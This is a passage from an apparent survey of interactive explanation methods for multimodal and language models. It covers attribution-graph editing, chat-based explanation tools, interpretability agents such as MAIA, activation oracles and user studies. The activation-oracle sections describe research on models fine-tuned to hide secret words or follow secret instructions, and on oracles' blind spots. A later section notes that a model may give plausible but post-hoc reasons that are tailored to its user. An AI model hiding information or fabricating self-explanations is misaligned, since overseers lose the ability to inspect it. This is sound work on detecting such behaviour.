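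Agreement between the sentence and the image region is evidence that the model relied on the region only to the extent that agreement would be less likely if it had not. In most of these designs, agreement is likely either way. Park and colleagues' text generator works from the highlighted cells, and in VALE, LLaVA describes the cut-out it receives. If region and sentence agreed in 95 percent of cases where the model relied on the region and 90 percent of cases where it did not, seeing them agree would raise the probability that the model relied on the region from an initial 50 percent to just 51 percent. A mismatch would be more informative, lowering the probability from 50 to 33 percent.

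Agreement between the written reason and the image region would be stronger evidence if separate procedures produced them. A developer could find the decisive region with a method like EAGLE, which hides and restores parts of the photo, and compare it with the reason the model wrote. If EAGLE marks the sausage and the sausage also appears in the written reason, then the reason includes at least one thing that affected the answer, though the developer still would not know which property of the sausage mattered.

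Editing the photo, as Ding and colleagues do to test written reasons, can narrow this down, for instance by changing only the sausage's colour. If the model works with crops, the original photo needs the same edit as the crop. Otherwise the model can still find the unedited sausage in the original.

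## Interactive explanations: selecting and editing

Besides asking questions, users can steer an explanation by selecting or editing. They can select something, such as a word of the answer, to see its scores. They can also edit something, such as the prompt or a value inside the model, to see whether the output changes.

### Selecting a position or a feature

The GoogLeNet network sorts photos into 1,000 classes. Each of its hidden layers applies hundreds of feature detectors, called channels, at every position of a grid over the photo. This produces a block of numbers, one for each combination of position and channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents interfaces for exploring this block.

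They first gave each channel an icon, an image optimised to activate that channel strongly. One icon shows floppy ears and another shows dog snouts. Given a photo of a Labrador retriever, the user can point to a position in the grid to see the icons of the channels active there, strongest first, and the classes that position supports. The user can also point to a channel to see a heatmap of where it is active and a list of the classes it supports. Clicking on the channel leads to related channels in earlier and later layers.

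To estimate how much a position supports class $c$, the interface multiplies each channel's activation by its gradient and adds up the results:

$$s_c = \sum_k a_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_k},$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of channel $k$ at that position and $y_c$ is the score of the class. Grad-CAM combines feature maps in much the same way, but it averages each gradient over the whole map and discards negative totals.

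A position's score combines all channels, and a channel's score combines all positions. The user can learn that the area around the head mattered, or that the floppy-ear detector did, but not that the detector mattered because of its activity at the head. Showing every neuron separately would preserve that information, but there are tens of thousands of them, so Olah and colleagues merge neurons that tend to be active together into a few groups, recomputed for each photo. Grouping also loses information, but the designer can choose whether the groups should best preserve the activations, the gradients or the contributions to the output.

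Dang and colleagues list the control signal for this work as "select pixel", which is misleading because the user selects a position in a hidden layer, or a channel. Olah and colleagues argue against using pixels as the unit of explanation, since the meaning of one pixel depends heavily on the others. Their own units have a similar weakness, because some neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and a single icon may show only one of them.

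### Selecting a word of the answer

*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo et al., 2024) introduced a chat interface for inspecting multimodal models. The user uploads a photo, asks a question and selects one or more tokens of the answer. The program stores the model's attention weights, so it can show how strongly the selected tokens attended to each image patch, separately for each layer and attention head. The user can also select patches to see which tokens of the answer attended to them.

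For a selected token, the tool also computes relevancy scores for the image patches and the words of the question, using an adapted version of Chefer and colleagues' method.

A third view shows a causal graph. For "yellow" in the answer "The man's shirt is yellow", the program takes the 50 image tokens with the highest attention values. It then uses the attention in the last layer to estimate which of them influence "yellow" directly and which do so only through others. The user can widen or narrow the selection by changing the permitted distance from "yellow" in the graph. In theory, masking the selected patches should make the model name another colour, but this still has to be tested because the graph is based on attention values alone.

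Ben Melech Stan and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 7B a photo of a garbage truck. The model answered yes when they asked whether the truck's door was open, and yes again when they asked whether it was closed. They then selected "open" in the first answer and "closed" in the second. For both words, the tool returned a map over the photo and a bar chart, and the question text had higher relevancy scores than the image. The model apparently took the state of the door from the question.

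Changing the question had already made the error obvious by producing two contradictory answers. Selecting the tokens only suggested a cause for the error.

The same model did better on the colour of the shirt. It answered "yellow" however the question was phrased, and its answer changed to match when the shirt was recoloured purple or green. For this question, the image had higher scores than the text. These two cases fit the idea that high text scores are a warning sign, but a proper test would use many questions to check whether answers with high text scores change more often when the question is reworded.

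### Editing the prompt

The image generator Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) is a web page that animates this process for people without technical knowledge. The user chooses one of 13 prompts and compares it with a variant that differs in a few words. For example, one prompt describes a cute bunny and includes the words "pixar character", which the variant omits. The page shows how both images develop and plots their paths on a two-dimensional map, with one point per step. The extra words make the bunny more cartoonish and colourful but don't change its pose. A slider controls how closely the image follows the prompt.

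Users can't enter their own prompts, so they can only test words that the developers thought of. Lee and colleagues computed everything in advance because generating a single image in a browser would have taken at least a few minutes. The comparison still tests the effect of the words if both images start from the same noise, because the model ran on both prompts.

In a study with 56 non-experts, 44 preferred Diffusion Explainer to a popular blog post. They rated it 4.16 out of 5 for helping them understand how changes to a prompt affect the image, compared with 2.86 for the blog post. These figures are self-reported. The study included a quiz, but its easy questions only checked that participants had used the tools.

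### Editing the attention map

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, let users intervene between the photo and the answer. Like the system by Park and colleagues, their model divides a photo into cells and weights them with an attention map before it picks an answer. In a procedure they call active attention, the user takes over part of the weighting:

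1. The user sees the photo, the question and the model's attention map, and predicts whether the model will answer correctly.
2. The model's answer appears, and the user draws a new map over the photo.
3. The program multiplies the numbers in each cell by the value the user has drawn there.
4. The model processes the changed cells with the same question and gives a second answer.

In symbols, the third step is

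$$v'_n = m_n v_n,$$

where $v_n$ holds the numbers for cell $n$ and $m_n$ is the user's value for it. Participants tried to correct the model when it was wrong and to change its answer when it was right.

Suppose the model answers "fries" when asked what food is on the plate, and the user draws a map that keeps only the sausage. If the second answer is "hot dog", the model could recognise the sausage but had given too much weight to other parts of the image. If it still says "fries", it may not recognise the sausage, or it may be answering mainly from the question, which the user's map can't change. Alipour and colleagues suspect that this limitation is one reason why active attention made participants more confident than those who saw only the model's own map, but no better at predicting whether the model would succeed. They also suggest allowing several rounds of drawing instead of one.

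### Editing a language model's features

Newer tools let users edit what a language model computes between its input and its output. Single neurons are poor targets for editing because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of a layer using a much larger set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas".

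Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released a library that connects such features in an attribution graph. The graph starts at the words of the prompt and ends at the likely next words, with the features that link them in between. It therefore explains an output of the whole model. Neuronpedia, a public website, offers the same method without any programming. A session has four steps:

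1. The user enters a prompt, for example one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program runs the model and computes how much each active feature contributed directly to every later feature and to the likely next words.
2. It removes the weaker connections and draws the graph. When the user clicks on a feature, it shows what fed into the feature, what the feature fed into, and the texts that activate it most.
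3. The user pins the features that seem important, groups similar ones and gives each group a label.
4. The user changes the values of a group, and the model runs again with the new values.

The first three steps involve only selecting. For the Dallas prompt, they suggest that the model Gemma 2 2B gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin". To test this, Hanna and colleagues found California features with a similar prompt about Oakland, then multiplied the values of these features by 10 and those of the Texas features by −4. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1 to 8.7 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely next word at 30.3 percent.

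Neuronpedia added this kind of editing to its graphs in August 2025. In the announcement, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the "capital" group, and the model answered "Texas". When Lin suppressed the "Texas" group instead, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the suggested steps but not proof.

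Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the library, likewise says that the graphs only "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. One reason is that the method holds the attention weights fixed, so a graph can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Another is that transcoders imitate the model imperfectly. The graph represents the difference as error nodes, which have no readable meaning, and it may miss important steps if much of the influence comes from them. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs that include attention, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. These were available for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

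### Which models the public tools cover

The tools need access to a model's internals, so they cover models with downloadable weights. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B, the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion. According to the same page, users can edit graphs for Gemma 2 2B on Neuronpedia.

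Users can browse single features in many more models. In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed about forty, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions in these models, and change some of them while chatting with a model. The strongest commercial models are missing. Their developers can apply the same methods privately, and Neuronpedia describes ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used attribution graphs and edits.

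A newer tool on the site, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model is using at a given point, including ones that never appear in its output. Neuronpedia reported in July 2026 that "spiders" topped the list when a Qwen model was given a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The user can replace one concept with another, for example "spiders" with "ants", and see whether the answer changes from eight to six. The site offers the lens for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Its makers found that such swaps could easily push smaller models too far, so they had to limit the change to fewer layers.

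These tools are mainly for text. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides VLM-Lens, a toolkit for models that also take in images. It extracts the output of any layer from 16 base models and more than 30 variants, but researchers still have to turn those outputs into an explanation.

### What an edit can show

When a user selects "open" in LVLM-Interpret, the model has already finished its answer. The selection determines which scores appear on the screen but doesn't change their values. An edit, by contrast, produces a second run to compare with the first. If nothing else has changed, the edit caused any difference in the output.

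A selection can also start a causal test. For example, a tool could run EAGLE on the selected word, hiding parts of the photo and recording the effect. The user would only choose the word to test, and the causal evidence would come from the altered photos.

An edit shows what the model does in the edited state, and the model may never reach that state by itself. The features in circuit-tracer are a clear case. A transcoder computes their values as

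$$z = f(W h + b),$$

where $h$ is the model's activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $f$ is a function that never returns a negative value. If a Texas feature has a value of 5, multiplying it by −4 gives −20, which no prompt could produce. The edit also moves the feature by 25 units, although 5 would be enough to switch it off. The model's answer shows that this direction can affect which city it names. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the model had simply failed to think of Texas. Even a value of 0 would be unusual, because the model would be processing "Dallas" without any of the features that normally accompany it.

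Edits differ a great deal in this respect:

| Edit | Could the edited state occur normally? |
|---|---|
| Asking whether the truck's door is closed instead of open | Yes |
| Leaving "pixar character" out of the prompt | Yes |
| Recolouring the shirt in the photo | Yes, if the retouching leaves no traces |
| Multiplying image features by a hand-drawn map | Probably rarely |
| Setting features to −4 times their value | No |

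The more natural edits are less precise. Changing a shirt to purple alters many values inside the model, so the new answer shows that colour matters but not which features carried that information. Editing a feature isolates one component but can have side effects. When Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish-language features to −2 times their value, Gemma 2 2B continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English, as they expected. But the continuation also put Jordan on the Boston Celtics, a team he never played for. The edit may have affected more than the language, or the error may be random, since the model was sampling its words. Repeating the run with and without the edit would help to distinguish these explanations, as would making an equally large change to unrelated features.

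### The cost of choice

Cappuccio and colleagues report that interface researchers want users to be able to explore explanations freely and get more detail when they need it. But that freedom makes it easier for users to find support for what they already believe.

Suppose a user is convinced that the model called the hot dog unhealthy because of the sausage. The user selects "no", looks through the attention maps for different layers and heads, and stops at one that is bright over the sausage. If each map independently had a 5 percent chance of looking like that by accident, the chance of finding at least one among 20 would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. The user might never check the word "healthy". A fixed heatmap can also be wrong, but the user can't keep looking for one that fits their belief.

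Attribution graphs involve even more choices. The user decides how many weak connections to hide, which features to group, what to call them and how strongly to change them. Someone who keeps increasing the strength until "Sacramento" appears has learned that some strength produces the expected answer, which is much less informative than a correct prediction made in advance. Examining everything would be impractical, since Olah and colleagues estimate that a person would need hours to understand all the channels that slightly influence a single image.

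Users can guard against this by writing down the edit, its strength and the expected result before they run it. They can also test the edit on a question it should not affect. If the features labelled "Texas" represent Texas, suppressing them should change the answer about Dallas, but the model should still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If that answer changes too, the label is wrong or the edit is too strong.

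Someone with a different guess can also help by examining the same case. Circuit-tracer saves a user's pinned features, groups and labels in the graph's URL, so a colleague can open the same graph and look at the features the first user left out.

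## Interactive explanations: asking questions

To select or edit something, a user has to know which word, patch or feature to choose. Asking a question in ordinary language doesn't require this knowledge. Depending on how they are produced, answers to the same question may look the same on the screen but rest on very different evidence. Suppose a user asks whether the hot dog model would still answer "no" if the hot dog had no bun. A language model could translate the question into a call to an explanation method and report the result. An agent could remove the bun from the photo, run the model again and plan further experiments. A separately trained model could answer from the numbers inside the hot dog model. The hot dog model could also answer the question about itself.

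### Translating the question into a tool call

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat interface for explaining classifiers that work on tables of data, such as patient records. A fine-tuned language model translates each question into a small command language for filtering the data, changing values, making predictions and computing explanations. A program runs the commands and inserts the results into prewritten sentences. In one example, the user asks how the predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index rose by 10. The program selects those patients, raises the value and runs the classifier again. The share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 percent.

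The program sets the probability of any token that would break the grammar to zero, so the language model can only write valid commands. If the model mistranslates a question, the command still runs, and the user gets a correct answer to a different question. The best version translated 64 to 77 percent of test questions exactly, depending on the dataset, but only 24 to 51 percent of those that needed command combinations absent from its training data.

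LIME and SHAP can rank the same features differently, so TalkToModel also chooses between them. It computes LIME scores with four settings and SHAP scores once, then shows the explanation that does best in a faithfulness test. The test adds small random noise to selected features and records how much the prediction changes:

$$\mathrm{Fudge}(f,x,m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\bigr|.$$

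Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability for the input $x$, $m$ marks the features that receive noise, and $\epsilon_n$ is one of $N$ = 10,000 random disturbances. TalkToModel computes this for an explanation's top feature, then its top two, and so on up to half of all features. It adds up the results and selects the explanation with the highest total.

Because the noise is small, the test has the weakness that DeepLIFT was designed to avoid. Where the output has stopped growing, a little noise doesn't change it, so even the features that produced the output score zero.

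*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the command language and the prewritten sentences with a single ready-made language model of 8 billion parameters. The model can call 11 functions, including one that returns the prediction, one that explains it and one for what-if questions. Developers describe each function in a few lines and connect it to their existing explanation methods.

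Suppose a user of the diabetes classifier has asked what it would predict for a patient with a glucose level of 50, and the answer was still "no diabetes". The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" SimXAI handles this question in three steps:

1. The language model reads the question together with the earlier conversation. It selects the what-if function and works out that "it" refers to glucose. If the conversation did not contain the missing information, it would ask the user.
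2. The function sets the patient's glucose to 105, runs the classifier on the changed record and returns the prediction.
3. The language model puts the result into a sentence: at a glucose level of 105, the patient is still likely to have no diabetes.

TalkToModel got the same question wrong. It left glucose at 50, set the BMI to 105 and reported that diabetes was likely. Its prewritten reply listed both values, so an attentive user could have spotted the mistake.

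SimXAI chose the right function for 86 percent of 462 single questions and 88 percent of 26 questions in short conversations. In longer conversations written by GPT-5.1, it chose correctly for 92.5 percent of 40 questions about a sentiment classifier and 96 percent of 31 questions about heart-rate prediction. These figures measure only the choice of function, so a system that picked the right function but confused glucose with BMI would still be counted as correct. TalkToModel's scores also depend on the details of each command, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. In a separate check, Nguyen and colleagues found that SimXAI used the earlier conversation properly in 91 to 95 percent of the answers that depended on it.

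The replies preserved what the functions had returned in 93.6 percent of cases for sentiment and 91.5 percent for heart rate. In the rest, the language model misreported a result that the software had computed correctly. TalkToModel's prewritten sentences largely prevent this kind of error, but developers have to write them. SimXAI can also decide that a question needs no function and answer from its general knowledge, in which case there is no computed result to preserve.

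Nguyen and colleagues stress that preserving a function's output does not show that the output is faithful to the classifier. If LIME returns misleading scores, even a perfect reply will repeat them. Speed would be another problem for large multimodal models, since a method as slow as EAGLE would delay the conversation by minutes.

### An agent that runs experiments

A fixed list of functions limits the user to questions that the developers foresaw. MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced, designs its own experiments. The original version runs on GPT-4V, a multimodal model from OpenAI, and writes short Python programs that combine several tools. If a user asks what a certain neuron in an image network responds to, an investigation might go like this:

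1. MAIA retrieves the 15 photos from a standard collection that activate the neuron most and forms a hypothesis, for example that the neuron responds to bow ties.
2. It writes prompts for an image generator to test this, such as a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child. It can also have an image editor change one thing in an existing picture.
3. It runs the network on the new images and measures how strongly the neuron responds.
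4. It keeps or revises the hypothesis and plans the next experiment, until it is ready to give a description and a short label.

Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to answer questions about a model's output as well as its neurons. They had it examine the score of a single output class to find out whether the images with high scores matched the class name. Used this way, MAIA explains the whole model, although Dang and colleagues' table lists it only for neurons.

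In another application, a network had learned to recognise four breeds of dog from photos in which each breed appeared against its own type of background, such as snow or a beach. MAIA looked for neurons that responded to a breed regardless of the background. The project page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), reports that a simple classifier built on the selected neurons came close to the accuracy of a network fine-tuned on balanced photos. This is good evidence for MAIA's findings, because the selection would be unlikely to work if MAIA had misjudged most of the neurons.

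The main evaluation compared descriptions of 100 neurons from each of three image networks. Each neuron had a description by MAIA and one by MILAN, an older system that only looks at a fixed set of photos. A quarter of the neurons also had a description by human experts who had the same tools as MAIA. From each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not. Another copy of GPT-4 then matched each description with the prompts that fitted it best and worst, and the researchers measured the neuron's response to images generated from those prompts. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'.

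A description can do well on this test even if it is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to anything round and the description says "tennis balls". Pictures of tennis balls will activate the neuron and pictures of a red bus probably won't, so the test may never reveal that oranges activate it too. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test is mainly useful for comparing methods. They therefore built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. MAIA's descriptions matched the correct ones about as well as human experts' descriptions did.

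MAIA can fail in the same way as the test. If it hypothesizes that a neuron detects tennis balls and it then generates only pictures of tennis balls, every result will support the hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. As a partial safeguard, MAIA can prompt a new instance of GPT-4V, which has no access to the earlier experiments, to describe what the images have in common.

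The image tools are another source of error. An editing tool meant to add horns to a horse may also change the shape of its head, and MAIA could then attribute the effect of the new head shape to the horns.

Later systems have kept the basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools but lets the agent reuse data from earlier experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models, with one agent coordinating several specialised ones.

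*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA for smaller models that can't process long texts. Its instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits at a time, and the agent has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. Small experiments keep the text short but make chance results more likely. If a neuron responded to half of all outdoor pictures, three kite pictures would all activate it one time in eight, even if it had nothing to do with kites.

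### A second model that reads activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder also puts activations into words, but there the user doesn't choose the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to examine and train it to work as follows:

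1. The examined model processes a text, and a program records its activations at one layer, with one list of numbers per token.
2. The user's question goes into a prompt for the oracle, together with the number of the layer and one placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
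4. The oracle processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

The third step uses the formula

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert},$$

where $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the recorded one, and the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, treated as a vector. If the recorded activation has a length of 200 and the oracle's own has a length of 10, the program shrinks the recorded one to 10 before adding it. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers without further adjustment.

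Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the examined model had received, such as which tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations it received. Training took 10 hours on one GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the equivalent of 90 hours on a newer GPU for a model with 70 billion.

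They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In a game called Taboo, a model had learned to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle had to name the word using the model's activations from a conversation that didn't contain it. It succeeded in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a task where the model followed a secret instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent.

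These tests address the concern that an oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which is known as text inversion. Such an oracle would reveal nothing that a reader couldn't learn from the text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for three models with downloadable weights answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly. The oracles evidently extracted some information that wasn't in the text, but they missed most of it. The examined models themselves answered more than 80 percent of open questions about these people when asked directly.

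Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence, because their training never rewarded them for expressing uncertainty.

### Better oracles and their blind spots

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced part of the problem to the training questions. Many asked for details that the activations probably didn't contain, so the oracle learned to guess or give vague answers. The researchers replaced them with questions written by a language model, which split another model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. An oracle trained on such questions has to learn where the reasoning is heading.

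Bauer and colleagues also used more text written by the examined model, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of these inputs. On their new benchmark, where 0 corresponds to guessing, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent, although they still find that oracles' answers frequently contain invented details.

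Users can reduce such errors by asking the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers. On the Taboo task, an improved oracle's unfiltered answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. About 18 percent of all cases therefore ended in a correct, accepted answer, so the filter discarded more correct answers than it kept.

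Agreement between repeated answers can't expose an error that the oracle makes every time. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found errors of this kind. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Then they trained oracles on activations from these versions, expecting each oracle to become a specialist for its own model's secret. Instead it became worse at finding that word. For models that gave helpful hints and had been fine-tuned only on the game, the results were:

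| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model, before it had a secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These rates are not comparable with Karvonen and colleagues' 21 percent, because the models, words and prompts were different.

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A simple classifier could still detect the hidden word in the oracle's own activations, so the information was present but wasn't reflected in the answer. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability again. One plausible explanation is that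 training teaches the oracle to ignore a signal present in every training example, because that signal doesn't help it tell one answer from another.

Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and five words. The gap was also smaller, and all the oracles did worse, on models that had learned to refuse requests for the secret word. Still, someone who suspects that fine-tuning has given a model a hidden habit should not rely on an oracle trained on that fine-tuned model. An oracle trained on the original model did better in this study, and comparing the two oracles could reveal a blind spot.

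An oracle's correct answer describes what an activation contains, but the model may not have used that information to produce its output. Natural language autoencoders have the same limitation.

### Conversation with the model itself

The simplest way to ask a chatbot about its behaviour is to ask the chatbot. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want to turn this into a method. They compare the model to a teacher, whose success depends on what the student understands. The approach has three defining properties:

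- **Proactive help.** The model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore, even if the user hasn't asked.
- **Many turns.** Understanding builds up over a conversation, with room for follow-up questions and corrections.
- **Mutual mental models.** The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user form an accurate picture of the model.

A chatbot that had called the hot dog unhealthy might notice that the user thinks the bread is the reason. It could then suggest comparing the hot dog with a cheese sandwich, ask the user to predict the answer, and adapt its next explanation to the result. MAIA, also an agent, shares only the proposal's ability to adapt to results. It does not track what the user understands.

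The proposal offers hypothetical examples but no experiments. In one example, a chess program that plays better than any human teaches its concepts to a strong player through puzzles of increasing difficulty. In another, researchers change a model's internal activations while it explains what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. Kim and colleagues suggest that a deceptive model would find it hard to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers see inside it.

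Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the user's questions become part of the method, so the explanation depends on how the conversation goes. If a user could ask any of four questions at each of five turns, there would be 1,024 possible conversations, even if the model always gave the same reply to the same history. Two users could get different explanations of the same answer, and a benchmark could cover only a small fraction of the possible conversations. Zhu and colleagues add that fluent reasons may not reflect the computation that produced an output, the problem with stated reasoning described earlier.

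Kim and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the user as "entangled" in the method, which makes it hard to reproduce results or run controlled comparisons. They expect conversation to be less complete than direct inspection of a model's internals, and recommend inspection for high-stakes uses where a model might be deceptive. They also accept that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior. But they expect users to learn things from conversation that a fixed explanation would not teach them, because a fixed explanation can't respond to a user's particular confusion.

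They propose several remedies. Other language models could play the user in early tests, and the model could write a summary at the end of each conversation for people to share and criticise. The summary would record what the model told the user, but it would come from the same model whose claims need checking. A better suggestion is to test whether users can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs after the conversation, though a user can pass this test even if the model's explanation was wrong. If the chatbot says it objects to processed meat but in fact reacts to the colour of the sausage, the user may still predict most of its answers correctly.

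Adapting to the user can also make false reasons more convincing. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that researchers should study the whole exchange, including its timing and tone, as the explanation. In one of their scenarios, a man tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. The assistant recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it cites both facts. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether the facts influenced the recommendation or the assistant used them to justify it afterwards. A model with accurate information about its user could more easily choose reasons that the user finds plausible.

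### Access, errors and what others can rerun

The approaches differ in the access they require and in the places where an error can enter:

| Source of the answer | Access to the explained model | Where errors can enter |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation method, called by a language model | Whatever the method needs; running the model is enough for LIME and the version of SHAP in TalkToModel | Translation of the question, the method itself, wording of the reply |
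| Experiments by an agent | Running the model on many new inputs, and reading activations if the question is about a neuron | One-sided or small experiments, faulty image edits, interpretation of the results |
| An activation oracle | The model's activations, and normally its weights to train the oracle | Guessing, reconstruction of the text, blind spots from training |
| The model itself | A chat window | Reasons that don't match the computation, adaptation to what the user wants to hear |

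Users of closed commercial models can't train an oracle or examine neurons, but they can ask the model about itself and test its answers by changing the input.

The objection about the path of the conversation applies to all of these approaches, since users always choose what to ask. It is less serious when the answer comes with something another person can rerun, such as SimXAI's function and its inputs (for example, a glucose level of 105) or MAIA's programs and test images. With an oracle, a colleague can ask a different question about the same activations or use a different oracle. When a model explains itself, it produces only text, and asking again may produce a different explanation.

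Chat interfaces can mix these sources. SimXAI, for example, answers some questions by running a function and others from general knowledge, all in the same fluent style. If the interface showed which function ran, along with its inputs and result, users could tell which answers were computed and catch the 6 to 9 percent of replies that misreport the result.

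## What user studies show about each form

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, while user studies compare people who get one explanation with people who get another, or none. An explanation can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A faithful heatmap doesn't help someone who misreads it, and unfaithful highlights can still improve decisions, as in the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

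### What the studies measure

The most direct test of understanding is to have users predict the model's answers to new questions. A user who can do this understands the model in at least one useful sense. Researchers often use an easier test, in which users predict only whether the model's answer will be right.

Other studies give users the model's advice and count how often they decide correctly. This is closer to how people use such systems, but it can hide over-reliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines as the share of wrong advice that people accept. Suppose a model's advice is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a new explanation leads users to accept two more of the 70 right suggestions and two more of the 30 wrong ones. They make as many correct decisions as before, but their accuracy when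 the advice is wrong falls by almost 7 percentage points.

Researchers also ask people which explanations they like, trust or find useful. These ratings are easy to collect but can't replace the other measures. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which users' preferences did not correlate with how well they could predict the model's behavior.

### Predicting when a VQA system will fail

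Alipour and colleagues had 90 people predict whether a visual question answering (VQA) system would answer questions about photos correctly. The system dates from 2017 and is far weaker than current multimodal models. After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer and the system's five most likely answers, so they could also learn from experience. The researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions.

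Each of the six groups had 15 people, who worked through as many questions as they could in a session of up to an hour:

| What the group saw | Trials | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4,124 | 275 |
| Attention map | 1,826 | 122 |
| Attention map that users could redraw | 1,021 | 68 |
| Highlighted objects | 1,435 | 96 |
| Boxes, a graph of the scene and text | 1,261 | 84 |
| All forms together | 846 | 56 |

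The groups made 10,513 predictions in total. All five groups that saw explanations predicted more accurately than the group that saw none. The explanations helped mainly when the system's answer was wrong (p < 0.0001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect). When the answer was right, the improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.061).

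These p-values are probably too small, because the chi-squared test that Alipour and colleagues used treats every trial as independent, although the same person made dozens or hundreds of predictions. The groups also differed in time and practice. People without explanations averaged at most 13 seconds per question, while those who saw all the explanations could spend about a minute, so some of the benefit may come from looking at the photo for longer. However, the group without explanations had the most practice, which should have helped it.

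People who saw all forms together did no better than people in the other explanation groups. In interviews, some said the amount of information overwhelmed them, and others were confused when the explanations conflicted. Redrawing the attention map made people more confident but no more accurate.

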